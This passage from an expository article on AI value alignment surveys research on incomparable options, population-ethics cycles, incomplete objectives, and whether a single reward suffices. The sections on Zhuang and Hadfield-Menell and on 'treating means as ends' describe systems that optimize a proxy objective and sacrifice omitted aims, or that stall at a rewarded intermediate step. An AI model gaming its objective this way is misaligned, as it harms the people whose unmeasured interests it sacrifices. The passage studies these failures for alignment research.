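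|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palliative care | 4 | 8 | 6.40 | 5.60 |
| Surgery | 8 | 4 | 5.60 | 6.40 |
| Surgery with an extra week of life | 8.2 | 4 | 5.68 | 6.52 |
| Surgery with better pain control | 8 | 7 | 7.40 | 7.60 |

The extra week improves surgery, but the doctor still can't rank it against palliative care. With better pain control, surgery beats palliative care at every weight in the range, although palliative care is still more comfortable. If the doctor could not narrow the range at all, she could reject only dominated options, which would leave her with the whole Pareto front.

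Drago and colleagues, who let raters answer that two options are incomparable, cite the economist Robert Aumann's 1962 argument that forcing a choice in such cases goes against the expert's rationality. They also note that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves questioned completeness, the assumption that any two options can be ranked. But finding the right set of utilities is difficult, even with a complete record of which options an expert can rank. Deciding whether three utilities are enough is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of options.

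A system also has to act when the options are incomparable, and treating them as equal can make the patient worse off. It could switch from the improved surgery to palliative care, since neither is better, and later from palliative care to the original surgery for the same reason. The patient would lose a week of life and gain nothing in return. A system that keeps a record of the options it has given up can avoid this.

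### Cycles in population ethics

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that high-stakes systems should not use an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. His evidence comes from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several principles which most people find reasonable can't all hold in one ranking. The argument runs as follows, with invented levels of welfare:

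1. Population A has 1,000 people with a welfare of 100 each. In population B, those people have 101 each, and there are 99,000 more people with a welfare of 1. Improving everyone's life and adding lives worth living doesn't make things worse, so B is at least as good as A.
2. Population C also has 100,000 people, all with a welfare of 3. It is more equal than B and has a higher average, so C is at least as good as B.
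3. Population D has 100,000 people with a welfare of 4 each. Everyone is better off than in C, so D is better than C.
4. A population of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living, so A is at least as good as D.

Together, these steps imply that A is better than itself. Anyone who wants a complete ranking has to give up one of the principles, and philosophers disagree about which. Learning the ranking from people doesn't help, because their answers to the four comparisons would form the same cycle, and the trained system would have to override at least one answer.

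Eckersley's alternative is to let the objective leave some comparisons uncertain. He proves that leaving just one uncertain is never enough. If only the comparison between A and D is uncertain, the first three steps still imply that D is better than A, so the comparison isn't uncertain after all. If it is also uncertain whether C is at least as good as B, the steps no longer imply this. When a comparison is uncertain, the system could do nothing, get a person's input, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, but Eckersley considers none of these ideal.

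The theorem matters most for decisions that affect who will exist, such as how a health system funds fertility treatment. It matters less for antibiotic, bail and transplant decisions, which mostly concern people who already exist. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between other aims, including fairness, and notes that research on fairness has its own impossibility results. But those results show that some statistics can't all be equal across groups at the same time. They don't involve a cycle of rankings, so his proof about uncertain comparisons doesn't apply to them.

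### When an aim is missing altogether

The repairs so far assume that the designer has listed every aim. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when the list is incomplete. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources. A system receives an objective that covers only some of these attributes and optimizes it as far as it can.

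Suppose a ward divides 10 hours of nursing between pain relief (x₁) and rehabilitation (x₂), and the true value is √x₁ + √x₂. The ward starts at (2, 8), with a value of 4.24. As a system maximises x₁ alone, the value rises to its maximum of 4.47 at (5, 5), falls back to 4.24 at (8, 2), and ends at 3.16 at (10, 0), where rehabilitation gets no time.

The first theorem is that if the system settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If any rehabilitation time were left, the system could turn it into more pain relief, so it would not have settled. Much the same happened to the aim of avoiding broad drugs when Boominathan and colleagues trained a policy on effectiveness alone.

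The loss in the nursing example is limited because time can't fall below zero. A second theorem gives two conditions under which the true value can fall below any level. First, any state far enough from the current one must be either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every value, the set of feasible states with at least that value must be compact.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. For example, suppose the value is −e^(−x₁) − e^(−x₂), the two attributes still add up to 10, and either can be negative. The value is about −0.01 at (5, 5), −148 at (15, −5) and −22,026 at (20, −10).

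Both theorems describe the end of the process, when the attributes compete for every remaining unit of resources. Before that point, omitted aims can improve along with the measured one, as happened with violent crime in the New York bail simulation. The theorems don't show how far a real system is from the point where further optimisation does harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies and a combination of them. The first holds the omitted attributes at their current levels, so any gain in the objective is a real gain. In the nursing example, this would prevent any change, because all 10 hours are in use and more pain relief would mean less rehabilitation.

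The second is to update the objective regularly. At (2, 8), value rises at a rate of about 0.35 per extra hour of pain relief and 0.18 per extra hour of rehabilitation, so the objective should cover pain relief. At (5, 5) the rates are equal, and the person should stop the system. This works only if the system doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for the person to react. If the system could destroy a lot of rehabilitation for a tiny gain in pain relief, the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately.

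At each review, the combined remedy puts the attributes that currently matter most and least in the objective and holds the others fixed. Suppose a ward divides 12 hours between three services as (1, 4, 7), and the true value is again the sum of the square roots. The objective covers the first and third services, so the system keeps the second at 4 hours and moves to (4, 4, 4), which raises the value from 5.65 to the maximum of 6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating such steps leads to the best state when returns diminish suitably. But the person has to know how much each attribute currently matters, including those not in the objective. The remedy therefore helps designers who can't write down every aim at once more than it helps designers who have overlooked one.

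An objective can also fail when it includes everything that matters but one reward is slightly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that gets a small reward for an intermediate step useful only as a means to the goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points and the system then typically needs 1,000 steps to get another chance, so pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 points per step. If the designer mistakenly gives 5 points for every step spent at the intermediate stage, the system earns most by staying there and never reaching the goal.

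### Is one reward enough?

Reinforcement learning researchers disagree about whether a single reward at each step can express every goal. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising a reward could produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. They said one reward can represent attitudes to risk and weighted combinations of objectives, and treated multi-objective learning as a specialised case.

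In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a single reward is a special case of a list of rewards, one with a single entry. They point out that fixed weights miss some trade-offs and that one number can't represent a strict priority. They also argue that animals have separate drives, such as hunger and thirst, whose importance changes with the situation.

The biological argument is weaker than it looks. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that the state can include an animal's situation, such as how hungry it is, so one reward function can give food more weight when the animal is hungry. According to the paper, the real difficulty is goals with limits, such as gathering food while keeping risk below a set level, which may require a random policy.

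If a hospital limits the average risk across its patients to 2 percent, the cheapest policy using treatments B and C gives B to ten patients in eleven, chosen at random, and C to the rest, at an average cost of 2.82. Under a single reward with fixed weights on risk and cost, B and C are equally good only if each percentage point of risk counts the same as 8.18 units of cost. But giving everyone B then earns the same reward and exceeds the risk limit, so no such reward makes the random policy the only best one.

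Vamplew and colleagues' practical arguments for separate rewards would hold even if a single reward could lead to the same behaviour. With separate rewards, engineers can change the balance between aims without starting again, and after a bad decision they can see which aim the system sacrificed.

Bowling and colleagues asked exactly when a single reward is enough. The four conditions guarantee a utility for each whole sequence of events, but a reward usually has to depend only on the latest step. Such a reward requires a fifth condition, which is that earlier steps may weaken the preference between two ways of continuing but must not otherwise change it.

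The doctor who valued a course of painkillers by its total relief or total alertness, whichever was lower, violates only this fifth condition, because the better drug for next month depends on which one the patient has already had. Adding the patient's running totals of relief and alertness to the state fixes this, since the reward can then be the increase in the lower total.

Skalse and Abate's result is more negative because they keep the states fixed. They prove that a single reward can reproduce a multi-objective ranking of all policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum. Apart from a few trivial cases, it cannot reproduce rankings based on strict priorities, thresholds or maximising the worst-served aim. They also prove that, with the usual discounting of later rewards, no step-by-step reward can reproduce the standard risk-averse ways of valuing total reward for all possible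 sequences. This contradicts Silver and colleagues' claim about risk, unless the state may include past rewards.

The result is about ranking every policy. A single reward can make any policy that takes a fixed action in each state the best one, by giving those actions a higher value, but the designer would have to know the best policy already. Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. For small environments that the designer fully understands, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) provides algorithms for several kinds of task that check whether a suitable reward exists and construct it if so.

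Skalse and Abate also discuss aims about what remains possible. A doctor may want to keep at least one effective antibiotic in reserve, even if the patient never needs it. If the designer knows the effects of every treatment in a hospital, they can write a reward that penalises each state with no effective drug left. But no single reward does this in every hospital, because the states to penalise depend on how resistance develops there.

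More recent work replaces the single reward with a representation suited to whichever condition fails. Drago and colleagues' method drops completeness and learns a list of utilities. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops continuity and uses a list of rewards in strict order of priority. It identifies a simple condition under which a decision-maker needs at least two rewards, and shows that the best policies under strict priorities, unlike the best policies under constraints, keep many of the convenient properties of single-reward policies.
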